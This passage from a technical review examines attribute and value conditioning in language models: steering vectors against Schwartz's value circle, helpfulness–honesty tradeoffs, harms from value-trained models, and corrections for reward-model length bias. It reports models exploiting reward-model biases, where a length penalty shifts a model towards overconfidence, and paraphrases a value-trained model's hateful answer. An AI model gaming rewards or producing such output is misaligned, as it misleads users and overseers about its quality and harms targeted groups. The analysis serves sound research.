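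| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The gap between the two kinds of method is clear, and it held with a fresh sample of items and when all the text was paraphrased. It also appeared under Moral Foundations Theory, a different account of morality that sorts moral concerns into two families. The gap probably arises because comparing activations captures how the model represents a value, while optimisation can arrive at any change that produces the right answer.

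It is less certain how closely the better vectors follow the circle. The best correlation, 0.51, means the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variance in similarity. Abootorabi and colleagues report that a correlation this high would arise by chance less than once in 10¹³ times, but their test treats the 190 pairs as independent. The pairs come from only 20 vectors, each of which appears in 19 pairs, so one oddly placed value affects 19 similarities. Shuffling the names of the values many times and recalculating the correlation would give a fairer estimate of this probability. The paper also gives the correlation for CAA on Llama-3.1-8B as 0.50 in one table and 0.37 in another, without explaining the difference.

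The labels are a bigger concern. The dataset's 25,517 items come from 9,324 labelled arguments, so an argument appears under nearly three values on average. If, say, 40% of the arguments for benevolence also express universalism, then the average for benevolence is partly an average for universalism, and the two vectors will be similar even if the two sets of items don't overlap. Crowdworkers probably give neighbouring values to the same argument more often than opposed ones. The circle could therefore come from the arguments and their labels, with the model contributing little beyond an ability to tell topics apart.

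Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis with as many single-label arguments as they could find, which made up about half of the new set. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA, but barely changed for ODESteer. On Llama, the correlation for CAA fell from 0.50 to 0.43. The gap between the two kinds of method remained.

They point out that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen, and conclude that the new sample was simply different. But the raw activations are averages over the same arguments, so overlapping labels would have inflated that correlation too. The optimised vectors come from the same items and show no circle, but this doesn't rule out the labels as a cause, because optimisation need not preserve what the items have in common. Half the items still carry several labels, so the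 overlap may also explain some of the remaining correlation.

Larger models follow the circle more closely. With CAA, the correlation rises from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.46 in the largest, and from 0.13 to 0.41 in Gemma 3. Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for every method in the one model tested with and without it, and CAA's correlation roughly halved. This matters for conditioning because developers usually condition a model by fine-tuning it further, and most of the evidence for the circle comes from base models.

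### Two dimensions are not yet a circle

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, provide a partial check on instruction-tuned models. They studied whether a model expresses a value the same way when prompted to as when unprompted. They collected answers to 26,334 real user queries, with and without a system prompt telling the model that it holds a value such as stimulation. GPT-4o-mini marked which answers expressed the value. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they subtracted the average activations of the answers that didn't express it from those of the answers that did. This gave a "prompted" vector from the answers with the system prompt and an "intrinsic" one from those without it. They used the direction most common to both as the value's shared axis.

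In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions account for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. For ten unrelated directions, they would account for little more than 22%, since ten points vary in at most nine dimensions after centring. When Bardi and colleagues measured how people's values changed over time, two dimensions accounted for about a third of the variance. The model's values are therefore closer than people's to the two-dimensional arrangement that the cosine rule implies.

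Schwartz's circle needs two dimensions, but it also puts the ten values in a particular order. To test the order, Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the axes to match the circle as closely as possible and measured the fit, where 1 is perfect. They did the same with random directions, and again with the names of the values shuffled.

| Model | Four groups: shared axes | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random directions | Ten values: shuffled names |
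|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A fit of 0.6 or 0.7 for Schwartz's four groups is unimpressive because random directions reach 0.53 to 0.56. Almost any arrangement of only four points can be rotated to fit fairly well. For the ten values, the shared axes beat shuffled names in all three models, but clearly beat random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper describes the alignment at this level as significant relative to random baselines, but this holds for both baselines only in that model. The weak fit is consistent with the drop after instruction tuning that Abootorabi and colleagues found, though the two studies used different values and data.

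Prompting also has an effect unrelated to the circle. Han and colleagues subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted one and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Telling a model to hold any value seems to push it partly the same way. The researchers interpret this shared part as a tendency to comply with instructions, but the evidence from ordinary tasks is mixed. Strengthening the shared part made two models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more often, by 5 or 6 percentage points, but it lowered the scores of two out of three models on a general test of instruction-following.

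The common part could produce the same off-target shifts for every value. One such shift may be narrower wording. Steering with prompted vectors gave slightly less varied text than steering with intrinsic ones, and the model relied on obvious words such as "achievement" and "goals". A user who raised benevolence, then raised tradition instead, might see the same loss of variety both times, which a theory of values would not explain.

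### From activations to answers

Similar directions inside a model don't guarantee linked behaviour, so Abootorabi and colleagues also measured behaviour directly. They steered two base models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards one value at a time, then asked them questions about each of the other 19, with a choice between a value-aligned answer and a neutral one. The results come close to a response matrix, with 380 off-target entries for each method. Each entry is the change in how often the model picked the aligned answer. The test sets had only about 20 questions per value, so one changed answer moves an entry by about 5 percentage points, but averages over many entries are more reliable.

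According to the abstract, steering one value correctly lifts compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. Suppression here is measured relative to average effects. Because some vectors are stronger than others and some values are easier to raise, the team subtracted the average of each row and column from every entry before testing the pattern. Suppose steering towards benevolence makes aligned answers 12 points more common for universalism and 4 points more common for power. If the average effect is 8 points and all values are equally easy to move, the adjusted figures are +4 and −4. Power then counts as suppressed, even though the model chose power-aligned answers more often than before.

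The adjustment is reasonable for testing whether the order of the effects matches the circle, but it can't show whether opposed values really fall, which is what a user would want to know. The answer options also limit the test. None of them opposes power, so a model that turns away from power can only pick a neutral answer.

Within these limits, the vectors from compared activations followed the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues averaged the adjusted effects at each of the ten distances around the circle and calculated how consistently they shrank with distance. A score of 1 means that every step further away gives a smaller effect. The four methods that compare activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama. The three that optimise behaviour scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama. With only ten distances, a score has to reach about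 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the lower scores for the methods that compare activations are weak evidence on their own.

Part of the difference may be due to the strength of the steering. The paper describes the two kinds of method as comparable on the target value, which is true for Qwen but not for Llama. On Qwen, OPT raised the share of aligned answers by 9.6 points and SAS by 10.0. On Llama, the three optimised methods raised it by 6 to 7.5 points, while CAA, SphericalSteer and SAS raised it by 18 to 20. When Abootorabi and colleagues pooled the results from both models, how well a method's vectors matched the circle had a correlation of 0.84 with their main measure of transfer between values. The gain on the target value had a correlation of 0.78, and 14 data points are too few to distinguish the two. On a second measure, which uses only the ranking of the effects, the gap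 in favour of the match with the circle was wider, at 0.18.

The labels can affect this test too. If many of the test questions about universalism also involve benevolence, a model steered towards benevolence should answer them differently, and the two values will appear linked. This would correctly measure the model's behaviour on those questions, but it would be little evidence of whether the model treats the two values as related when only one is at stake.

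In a model that takes value settings, the same overlap could cause linked shifts as well as distort the measurement. Such a model would have to be trained on text labelled with values. If that text included the same arguments, a user who set only benevolence would tend to get universalism too, just as a user who sets only helpfulness tends to get long answers. Neighbouring values could then rise together even if the base model did not represent values in a circle.

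As with verbosity, filling in every setting should weaken this effect if the labels are accurate and unusual profiles, such as high benevolence with low universalism, aren't too rare in training. Research on models that serve people with different values, such as *ValueFlow* (2026), which Abootorabi and colleagues cite, is well suited to testing this. The experiment would fill in a response matrix for a full profile of values, using signed raw changes.

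## When is a linked shift a fault?

Suppose a user raises a model's benevolence and its universalism rises too, as Schwartz's theory predicts. Chen and Shen count this as part of the "tax" on changing a value, even if the extra universalism does some good. Abootorabi and colleagues count it as a success. They suspect the steering method relies on a shortcut and hasn't captured what benevolence means if the related values don't move.

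### Precision or coherence

The argument for precision is that people who change one setting want to know what they will get. Chen and Shen argue that unintended shifts in other attributes make a change less precise and reduce the designer's control. Even a shift in a closely related value can be unwelcome. For example, a parents' association might raise benevolence in its chatbot to encourage members to look after each other, then find that the chatbot keeps urging them to support distant causes.

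The case for coherence is that a value's meaning depends partly on its relations to other values. We would be puzzled by someone who claimed to care far more about obeying rules but was just as keen as before to ignore rules they disagreed with. Similarly, if a model's conformity rises but its self-direction doesn't change, the model may only have learned to use words associated with conformity.

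Both sides want predictable models. For Chen and Shen, that means that when one value changes, the others stay the same, while for Abootorabi and colleagues it means the others change in a known pattern. Abootorabi and colleagues also suggest that steering a behaviour such as politeness might suppress honesty or increase conformity as a side effect, and that steering through values might give more control, though they haven't tested this.

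Each team's ideal scores poorly on the other's measure. Chen and Shen's tax is high when the values follow the circle closely. Abootorabi and colleagues multiply each adjusted side effect by the cosine of the angle between the two values and average the results. A method with no side effects would score 0, but so would one whose side effects were scattered at random, so a user can't tell the two apart from a low score.

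Chen and Shen are less firm than their definition suggests, since in their limitations they call the tax a descriptive measure, set no threshold for an acceptable amount, and leave its interpretation to the application. They also cite the tax's supposed match with the circle as evidence that it reflects real structure, yet propose that future methods should reduce it, which would weaken that structure too.

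Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Yeste and Rosso used Schwartz's circular ordering of values to help software label the values in a text, the sets of labels fitted the circle better than with a random ordering, but accuracy changed by no more than 0.001. Describing the circle in a language model's prompt made its labels more coherent but slightly less accurate.

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking whether the user set the other value. A user who sets only benevolence leaves the model to fill in the rest, and the usual human pattern is a reasonable default. If the user has also set universalism to 2, a rise in universalism goes against an explicit request. Both teams changed one value at a time without specifying the others, so neither tested this case.

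### What the user asked for, and what is possible

Even when the user has set both attributes, it may be impossible to change one without changing the other, depending on why they are linked.

Some links between attributes are artefacts of how the training data was rated. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg and raises helpfulness from 3 to 4. The model adds a paragraph on the history of egg timers, because answers in its training data were scored higher for being longer. This shift is a fault because the answer is longer but no more helpful. The model could have used the same space to give separate times for soft and hard yolks.

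Other links come from what the attributes mean. Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and the model is set to helpfulness 4 and correctness 0. The answer "1975" satisfies the correctness setting, but it can't be fully helpful to someone who wants to know the year. A teacher might want wrong dates for a quiz, but should ask for them in the prompt, and a plausible wrong date would then be a correct response. If a judge gave "1975" a 4 for helpfulness when the user wanted the real year, the developer should suspect the judge.

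Correctness and helpfulness don't always change together. A long answer about the Wall with one misspelt street name might lose a point for correctness and still be as helpful as before. Lowering helpfulness needn't lower correctness either, since a correct answer is unhelpful in a language the user can't read. A developer should expect a large shift in helpfulness when correctness drops to 0, but should investigate a large shift when correctness drops only from 4 to 3. If no answer can satisfy both settings, it would be better to tell the user than to break one of them silently.

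A conflict of aims is harder to judge, because whether both aims can be met depends on the question. Suppose a school raises conformity in its advice chatbot and leaves self-direction where it was. A student asks whether to study law, as her parents want, or music, as she wants. The chatbot could suggest a compromise, but if it has to recommend one course, giving more weight to her parents' wishes means giving less to her own. The school asked for roughly this when it raised conformity. But if the settings are levels, it also asked for self-direction to stay the same.

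The student then asks for ideas for a short story. Respect for social norms doesn't require a dull plot, so if the chatbot's ideas become more conventional, the school has lost originality it didn't agree to give up. A developer should therefore measure the shift separately on prompts that force a choice and prompts that don't.

### Links that change with the prompt

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that helpfulness and honesty can support each other on one prompt and conflict on another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with a separate output head for each attribute, using preference pairs for that attribute. The user can choose one head or a weighted mixture.

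In one example, the more careful answer was also the more useful one. When asked for a way to scan files for credit card numbers, the helpfulness head wrote a usable script, but it told the user to install a module that already comes with Python, and the script printed the card numbers on the screen. The honesty head recorded only where the files were and warned against storing the numbers. A mixture of the two heads gave a clear script without the helpfulness head's mistakes.

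In another prompt, the model had to use a passage to answer what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head's answer included speculation about Ronaldo's future, while the honesty head's answer kept to the passage. Shen and colleagues present this as a conflict, but it may partly result from how the answers were rated. Speculation can make an answer sound more helpful, but it doesn't tell the reader what the president thinks. The model could have been more helpful without being less honest by explaining which points the passage left open.

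These two prompts were hand-picked, but the scores across the full dataset are also mixed. Helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.715 but disagree in 24.2% of samples. If a sample is a pair of responses, this rate is expected, because the Gaussian formula for the conflict rate gives about 25%.

Shen and colleagues then built a set of 7,500 pairs in which the more helpful response was the less honest one:

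| | Helpfulness, all pairs | Honesty, all pairs | Helpfulness, conflicting pairs | Honesty, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness head** | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| **Honesty head** | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| **Equal mixture** | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

With all the pairs, the equal mixture beat both heads on both attributes. With only the conflicting pairs, each head was best at its own attribute and the mixture fell in between. Whether the two attributes improved together or traded off therefore depended on which pairs were used.

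It isn't clear whether the conflicting pairs changed the training, the test or both. Shen and colleagues describe them as a separate benchmark, but the untrained model's scores in the two experiments are identical to four decimal places, so the test prompts may have been the same, with only the training pairs changed. In that case, the results show what a model learns from conflicting examples, not how it behaves on prompts where the attributes conflict.

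### Links that make sense but do harm

If a model's values should be linked as people's are, the model might also pick up the harmful behaviour that goes with some of those values. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, tested this by training 154 versions of Llama-2 7B, each with a different profile of Schwartz's ten values. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or one higher-order group of values scored 6 and all others scored 1. The other 140 came from real people in the European Social Survey, with ten chosen for their similarity to each extreme profile.

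Each model learned to write arguments that fitted its profile, then to predict how far it would agree with statements about values. The arguments came from the collection that Abootorabi and colleagues later used. On a values questionnaire, the trained models matched their profiles more closely than a model given the profile in its prompt (average squared error of 0.076 versus 0.108). Users can't adjust these models' settings, but comparing models with different profiles gives some idea of what would happen if they could.

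Choi and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 provocative sentences, ten times each. The value-trained models produced at least one toxic continuation for 30.9% of the sentences, compared with 17.0% for the original model and 17.7% for the model with a profile in its prompt. In a separate test, value training raised the share of continuations that were negative about a social group from 7.6% to 18.5%. But training on dialogue summaries, which has nothing to do with values, raised it to 22.4%, so the increase in bias may be a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

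A classifier rated only five of the more than 8,000 training samples as potentially toxic, so toxic text doesn't explain the result. However, the arguments were about contentious social issues, and training on them might have had this effect whatever the value profile. Training a model on the same arguments with the value labels shuffled would help show whether the profile or the subject matter caused the result.

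To find out which values went with which harms, the team gave the models harmful requests in 25 categories and used regression to relate the share of harmful responses to each value's level. These are the main associations they discuss:

| Value | More harmful responses about | Fewer harmful responses about |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
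| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | – |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | – |
| Security | – | Personal financial advice |

The link between power and hate speech is the clearest example of a link that makes psychological sense but is unwanted. Choi and colleagues show a model trained to value power answering a racist question about Black History Month by calling Black people worthless, while the original model spoke of appreciating them as human beings. Someone who raises power to get a tougher negotiation coach hasn't asked for this. The link also seems avoidable, because achievement is next to power on the circle and was associated with less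 hate speech.

The psychological explanations for the other links are weaker, because Choi and colleagues came up with them after seeing the results and could often have explained the opposite result too. They cite research linking power to violence in people, but their power-trained models gave fewer harmful responses about violence. They attribute this to arguments in the training data that defend power on the grounds that violence must be prevented. They also cite research linking conformity to low political activism, then explain the opposite result by suggesting that conformists attack out-groups. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 possible associations, of which about 12 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

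The harms don't follow the circle closely either. A harm that did should rise with values on one side and fall with those on the other, but harmful responses about political campaigning rose with hedonism, universalism and conformity, which are spread almost evenly around the circle.

As a remedy, Choi and colleagues tried telling the models to disregard the value associated with a harm. They tested this on the three categories with the strongest positive associations, using 11 value-trained models for each value. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies):

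| Harm (value to disregard) | No instruction | Told to be safe | Told to disregard the value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

Telling a model to disregard the value reduced harm more than directly telling it to be safe. But for three newer models without value training, the safety instruction worked better in seven of nine comparisons, and adding the instruction to disregard the value helped in only two. The improvement also doesn't prove that the named value caused the harm, because being told to disregard any value might make a model more cautious, and no test used an unrelated value.

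The original model scored 4.31, 3.51 and 3.94 for harm in the three categories, and the value-trained models scored lower in all three, even with no added instruction. The associations compare value-trained models with each other, so a positive association doesn't mean that training on a value made the model more harmful than the original.

The remedy also works against the user's request, because it tells a model trained to value universalism to stop doing so. Applying it only to risky requests would limit the damage, but, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, a developer would first have to identify which values go with which harms. They measured only how harmful the responses were, so it isn't known how much of the requested value the model would keep if the instruction also applied to ordinary questions.

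## Can the attributes be made to move separately?

Attributes can often be made to move separately, up to a point. A developer can reduce an off-target shift by changing the attributes, the rewards, the training data, the decoding method, or the settings. Most of these remedies shrink the intended change or make the settings harder to interpret, and some move the shift to an unmeasured attribute.

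### Choosing different attributes

The simplest remedy is to merge settings that hardly differ. Correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the average of the two standardised scores accounts for 97% of their combined variance. A single setting would lose little on most prompts, but it would miss cases where the two attributes differ, such as a correct answer in a language the user can't read.

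ArmoRM, the reward model that Tsoi and Dönmez used as a scorer, keeps similar attributes separate. Its 19 outputs include one for helpfulness as HelpSteer's annotators rated it and another for helpfulness as GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, kept such pairs apart because the raters and their guidelines differed. This makes sense in a reward model, where an extra output adds almost no computation, but a user with two helpfulness settings wouldn't know which one to change.

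For human values, a developer could replace ten settings with the circle's two main axes, which run from conservation to openness and from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. This would lose nothing if values followed the cosine rule exactly, but two dimensions miss much of how people's values change and some of the variation inside language models, including differences between neighbouring values. For example, Choi and colleagues associated power with more hate speech and achievement with less, but a user with only two axes couldn't ask for achievement without getting most of power too.

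The opposite approach is to require a full profile, with a level for every value. This doesn't break any links between values, but it leaves the model no levels to fill in. Developers can also take the profiles from survey respondents, as Choi and colleagues did, so that every combination is one that a real person holds. But these profiles keep the links between values found among the respondents, so a user who switches to a more benevolent person's profile will probably get more universalism as well.

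### Rotating to uncorrelated components

Another option is to replace correlated attributes with combinations of them that aren't correlated. Take two attributes with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference have these variances:

variance of the sum = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6

variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

The sum carries 90% of the total variance and the difference 10%. Their covariance is the variance of attribute 1 minus the variance of attribute 2, which is zero here. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated combinations of any number of attributes and ranks them by how much variance they carry.

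The new settings are harder to name. If the attributes are helpfulness and verbosity, their sum is something like thoroughness, and their difference is helpfulness relative to verbosity. With ten attributes, each new setting may mix all ten.

Rotation doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed to change one attribute alone, either, because short, helpful answers are just as rare after the attributes are renamed. To raise helpfulness by one point and leave verbosity unchanged, the user has to raise both the sum and the difference by one point, which is 0.53 standard deviations for the sum and 1.58 for the difference. The squares of these add up to 2.8, the same factor by which holding verbosity fixed raised the KL divergence before the rotation.

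Two components that are uncorrelated on one dataset can still be dependent. For example, answers can be most helpful at a medium length even when helpfulness and length are uncorrelated. The components may also be correlated on other data. If attribute 1 had twice the variance of attribute 2 in a new set of responses, with the same correlation of 0.8, the sum and the difference of the attributes would have a correlation of 0.51.

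Whether uncorrelated components give separate control depends on why each original setting also moved the other attribute. Rotation works in the example of noisy labels, where raising one setting by one unit moved its own attribute by 0.53 and the other by 0.25. Raising the sum setting by one unit moves the sum by 0.78, raising the difference setting by one unit moves the difference by 0.29, and neither affects the other. This holds only because the two labels are equally noisy. If annotators judged verbosity more accurately than helpfulness, each rotated setting would also move the other component.

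In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to preferences without using attribute ratings. They took about 550,000 pairs of responses, ran each response through a language model or reward model, and recorded the vector just before the final output. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's. PCA on these differences gave thousands of directions at right angles to each other. Each direction can serve as a reward, which scores a new response by taking the dot product of the direction and the response's vector.

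The case for this method rests on its experiments, because the mathematical argument doesn't work as printed. Luo and colleagues centre the differences so that they average zero, then approximate the usual training objective to show that the best reward direction is a principal component. But the constant in their approximation has to be negative, and the only solution to the resulting equation is then a reward of zero. This is expected because centring removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which shows which kind people prefer.

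The researchers tested the top 100 directions on small sets of comparisons for particular qualities. These are the results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, next to an ordinary single reward trained on the same data:

| Quality | Single reward | Best direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 (tied with 26) |
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
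| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |

Direction 9 is the most accurate for both user-friendliness and humour, and direction 12 for both storytelling and creativity. The directions are at right angles inside the model, but they don't match the named qualities one to one, so a user who turned up direction 9 to add humour would presumably change user-friendliness too. Choosing the best of 100 directions for each quality also inflates the accuracies somewhat. Some categories have little more than 80 comparisons, and on a set of that size the best of 100 directions would score about 64% even if all of them were no better than chance.

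Luo and colleagues avoid the naming problem by not asking users to set the directions. A new user supplies a few comparisons, and the directions that predict them better get more weight. They report that this method outperformed both a single reward and earlier methods that combine several rewards. It is a good way to personalise a model, but it lacks the labelled settings that conditioning is meant to provide.

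### Removing length from the reward

If a reward model favours length for its own sake, the developer can try to take length out of the score. ArmoRM does this by subtraction. Each of its rewards rᵢ becomes

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

where r_verbosity is the score learned from HelpSteer's verbosity ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected reward had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. A small network then reads the prompt and decides how much weight each corrected reward gets. These weights can't be negative, so without the correction the network would have no way to cancel a preference for verbosity that the rewards shared.

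ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size and family. The largest gains were on hard chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). But ArmoRM differs from the ordinary model in its attribute ratings and prompt-dependent weights as well as its verbosity correction, and the published comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Subtraction also penalises words the user needs. Suppose λ is 0.5 and both attributes are scored from 0 to 1. The full answer about freezing rice scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for verbosity, while "Yes" scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. The corrected helpfulness scores are 0.55 for the full answer and 0.6 for "Yes", so "Yes" ranks higher even though it omits the safety advice.

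Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, train the separation into the reward model instead. Their model has two outputs, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L), and training minimises the sum of three losses:

- **Ranking:** −log σ(Q + L for the chosen response − Q + L for the rejected one). The two outputs together have to explain people's choices, so the length output can absorb any preference for long answers.
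- **Length:** |correlation of Q with word count| − correlation of L with word count. This pushes the quality output's correlation towards 0 and the length output's towards 1. The count is in tokens.
- **Orthogonality:** the absolute product of the two outputs' weight vectors, which is zero when they are at right angles.

When developers then train a chat model, they throw away L and use only Q.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer |
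|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Length and orthogonality losses | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished, while accuracy fell by about one point. The last two columns are less impressive. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Given that figure and the accuracies, the ordinary model must have picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the full ODIN model in about 73%, which is still more often than people did.

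The likely explanation is that Chen, Zhu and colleagues calculated the correlation across responses to many prompts, and differences between prompts can hide a preference within each one. Part of the remaining gap could be legitimate if the longer answers people chose were also more clearly better.

ODIN did improve the trained models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with many combinations of training settings and plotted GPT-4's judgements against average answer length. Models trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward at every length from about 210 tokens up, even when the ordinary reward was combined with a tuned length penalty. Eight students who compared answers from models of similar average length also preferred ODIN's, though they had been instructed to value brevity.

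Later methods drop the assumption that reward rises linearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small extra model to learn the shape of the relationship, and reports gains when picking the best of several answers and in DPO training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularisation term to reward training and reports better results than a length penalty. But in *One Bias After Another*, a reward correction did not lower the rank correlation between length and reward in any of four tests, and in one of them the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

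A correction that shortens answers may shift the problem to another attribute. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. With a penalty, the answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

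The researchers argue that the model can no longer earn reward through length, so it exploits another quality that the reward model favours. A simpler possibility is that the length penalty encourages the model to drop expressions of doubt because they take up tokens, whether or not the reward model favours confidence. Training with only the length penalty would help to distinguish these explanations. In either case, the user's request for brevity lowered the model's accuracy.

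The paper also proves that no score calculated only on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias to another attribute or made the answers worse. ArmoRM's λ, for example, comes from a fixed set, but training changes which responses the model writes, and the right λ may be different for the new ones. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods, and none was published with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing each correction on at least two models, using the corrected reward either to train them or to pick their best answers, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness.

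### Rebalancing the training data

Corrections to a reward don't help a level-conditioned model that has seen too few short, helpful answers. For that, the developer has to change the examples. In the made-up training set of 10,000 responses, 4,500 were helpful and wordy, 4,500 were neither, and each of the two mixed combinations had 500. There are three ways to even them out:

- Discard responses from the common combinations, which leaves 2,000.
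- Count each rare response nine times. This keeps all 10,000 but is only about as informative as 3,600 balanced ones, because so much depends on the same 1,000 responses.
- Write 8,000 new responses with the rare combinations.

The new responses are most useful as counterfactual pairs, two versions of the same response that differ in one attribute. An editor could remove only the repetition from a helpful, wordy answer, or remove the one fact the user needs from a concise answer. The developer then knows which attribute changed without relying on a noisy rating. This requires careful editing, because attributes linked by definition can't always change alone.

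*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarises two attempts to apply this to reward models. Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. Crome, a 2025 method, adds edited answers so that the reward model learns to distinguish real improvements from changes in style. Balancing alone seems weak, since Chen, Zhu and colleagues say that Singhal's changes to the data either lowered the reward model's accuracy or did little to reduce the link with length.

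An earlier method used counterfactuals to correct a classifier. Words such as "gay" often appear in toxic posts, so a toxicity classifier may treat the word itself as toxic, and a model trained to avoid toxicity then avoids the subject. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, measured a word's own effect by replacing it with likely alternatives and averaging the change in the classifier's score:

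effect of a word = average of [score of the sentence − average score with the word replaced]

With one classifier, "gay" had a toxicity score of 0.65 but an effect of 0.20, and "black" had a score of 0.34 but an effect of 0.07. The lower numbers overstate the improvement, because an effect is a difference between two scores and will usually be smaller than either one, even for toxic words. The published table covers only words for social groups, so it doesn't show whether the method still detects real insults. Madhavan and Wadhawan also tested only classifiers, not generated text.

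Balancing the data helps less in weight conditioning, because the shift depends on which attributes occur together in the responses the model itself might write. Even if a reward model is trained on perfectly balanced data, most of the responses it scores as helpful will still be long. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that the base model's own associations can also persist.

### Treating length as a constraint

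Instead of giving length a weight, a developer can set a limit on it. In Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, this is the idea behind MOPO, an algorithm that maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. To limit length, the developer would treat the negative of the word count as one of those other objectives:

maximise average helpfulness − b × KL divergence, subject to average length ≤ limit

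The solution is the same kind of model as in weight conditioning, but training finds the weight on brevity that just meets the limit, so nobody has to guess it. This makes the request easier to state without weakening the tradeoff between the attributes. In the example with two rewards correlated at 0.8, holding attribute 2 fixed requires a weight of −0.8 for every unit of weight on attribute 1. For the same KL divergence, attribute 1 then rises only 60% as far as it would if attribute 2 were free to change.

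This is closer to what users of a verbosity setting want than directional preference alignment, which lets them choose only an exchange rate between helpfulness and verbosity. Agnihotri reports that MOPO works on models with billions of parameters and isn't sensitive to its training settings. He also notes that older methods, which adjust the penalty during training, often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate.

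A limit on average length doesn't control the length of individual answers. The model could meet it by answering hard questions at length and easy ones briefly, which is desirable, or by rambling on some prompts and leaving out safety advice on others. The limit is also part of the training objective, so a developer who wants to offer several lengths must train several models or include the limit in the model's input.

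### Correcting for overlap at decoding

When a system adds up separate models' log-probabilities with fixed weights, attributes that overlap in meaning can weaken each other, as a child's tone weakens formality. Yang and colleagues multiply each model's log-probability by a coefficient that depends on the word:

coefficient = 1 + 1 / P(word)

where P is the probability that this model gives the word. They derive the coefficient by requiring the models to share as little information as possible once the final word is known, and they add a small term for the probability that each model would have chosen a different word.

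The final formula probably does not correct for overlap between attributes. Each coefficient depends only on one model's probability P, so it is the same whether or not another attribute overlaps with that model's attribute. And because 1/P becomes very large for unlikely words, Yang and colleagues replace P with σ(P) in practice, which keeps the coefficient between 2.4 and 3. Its main effect is a slightly heavier penalty on words that the model considers unlikely.

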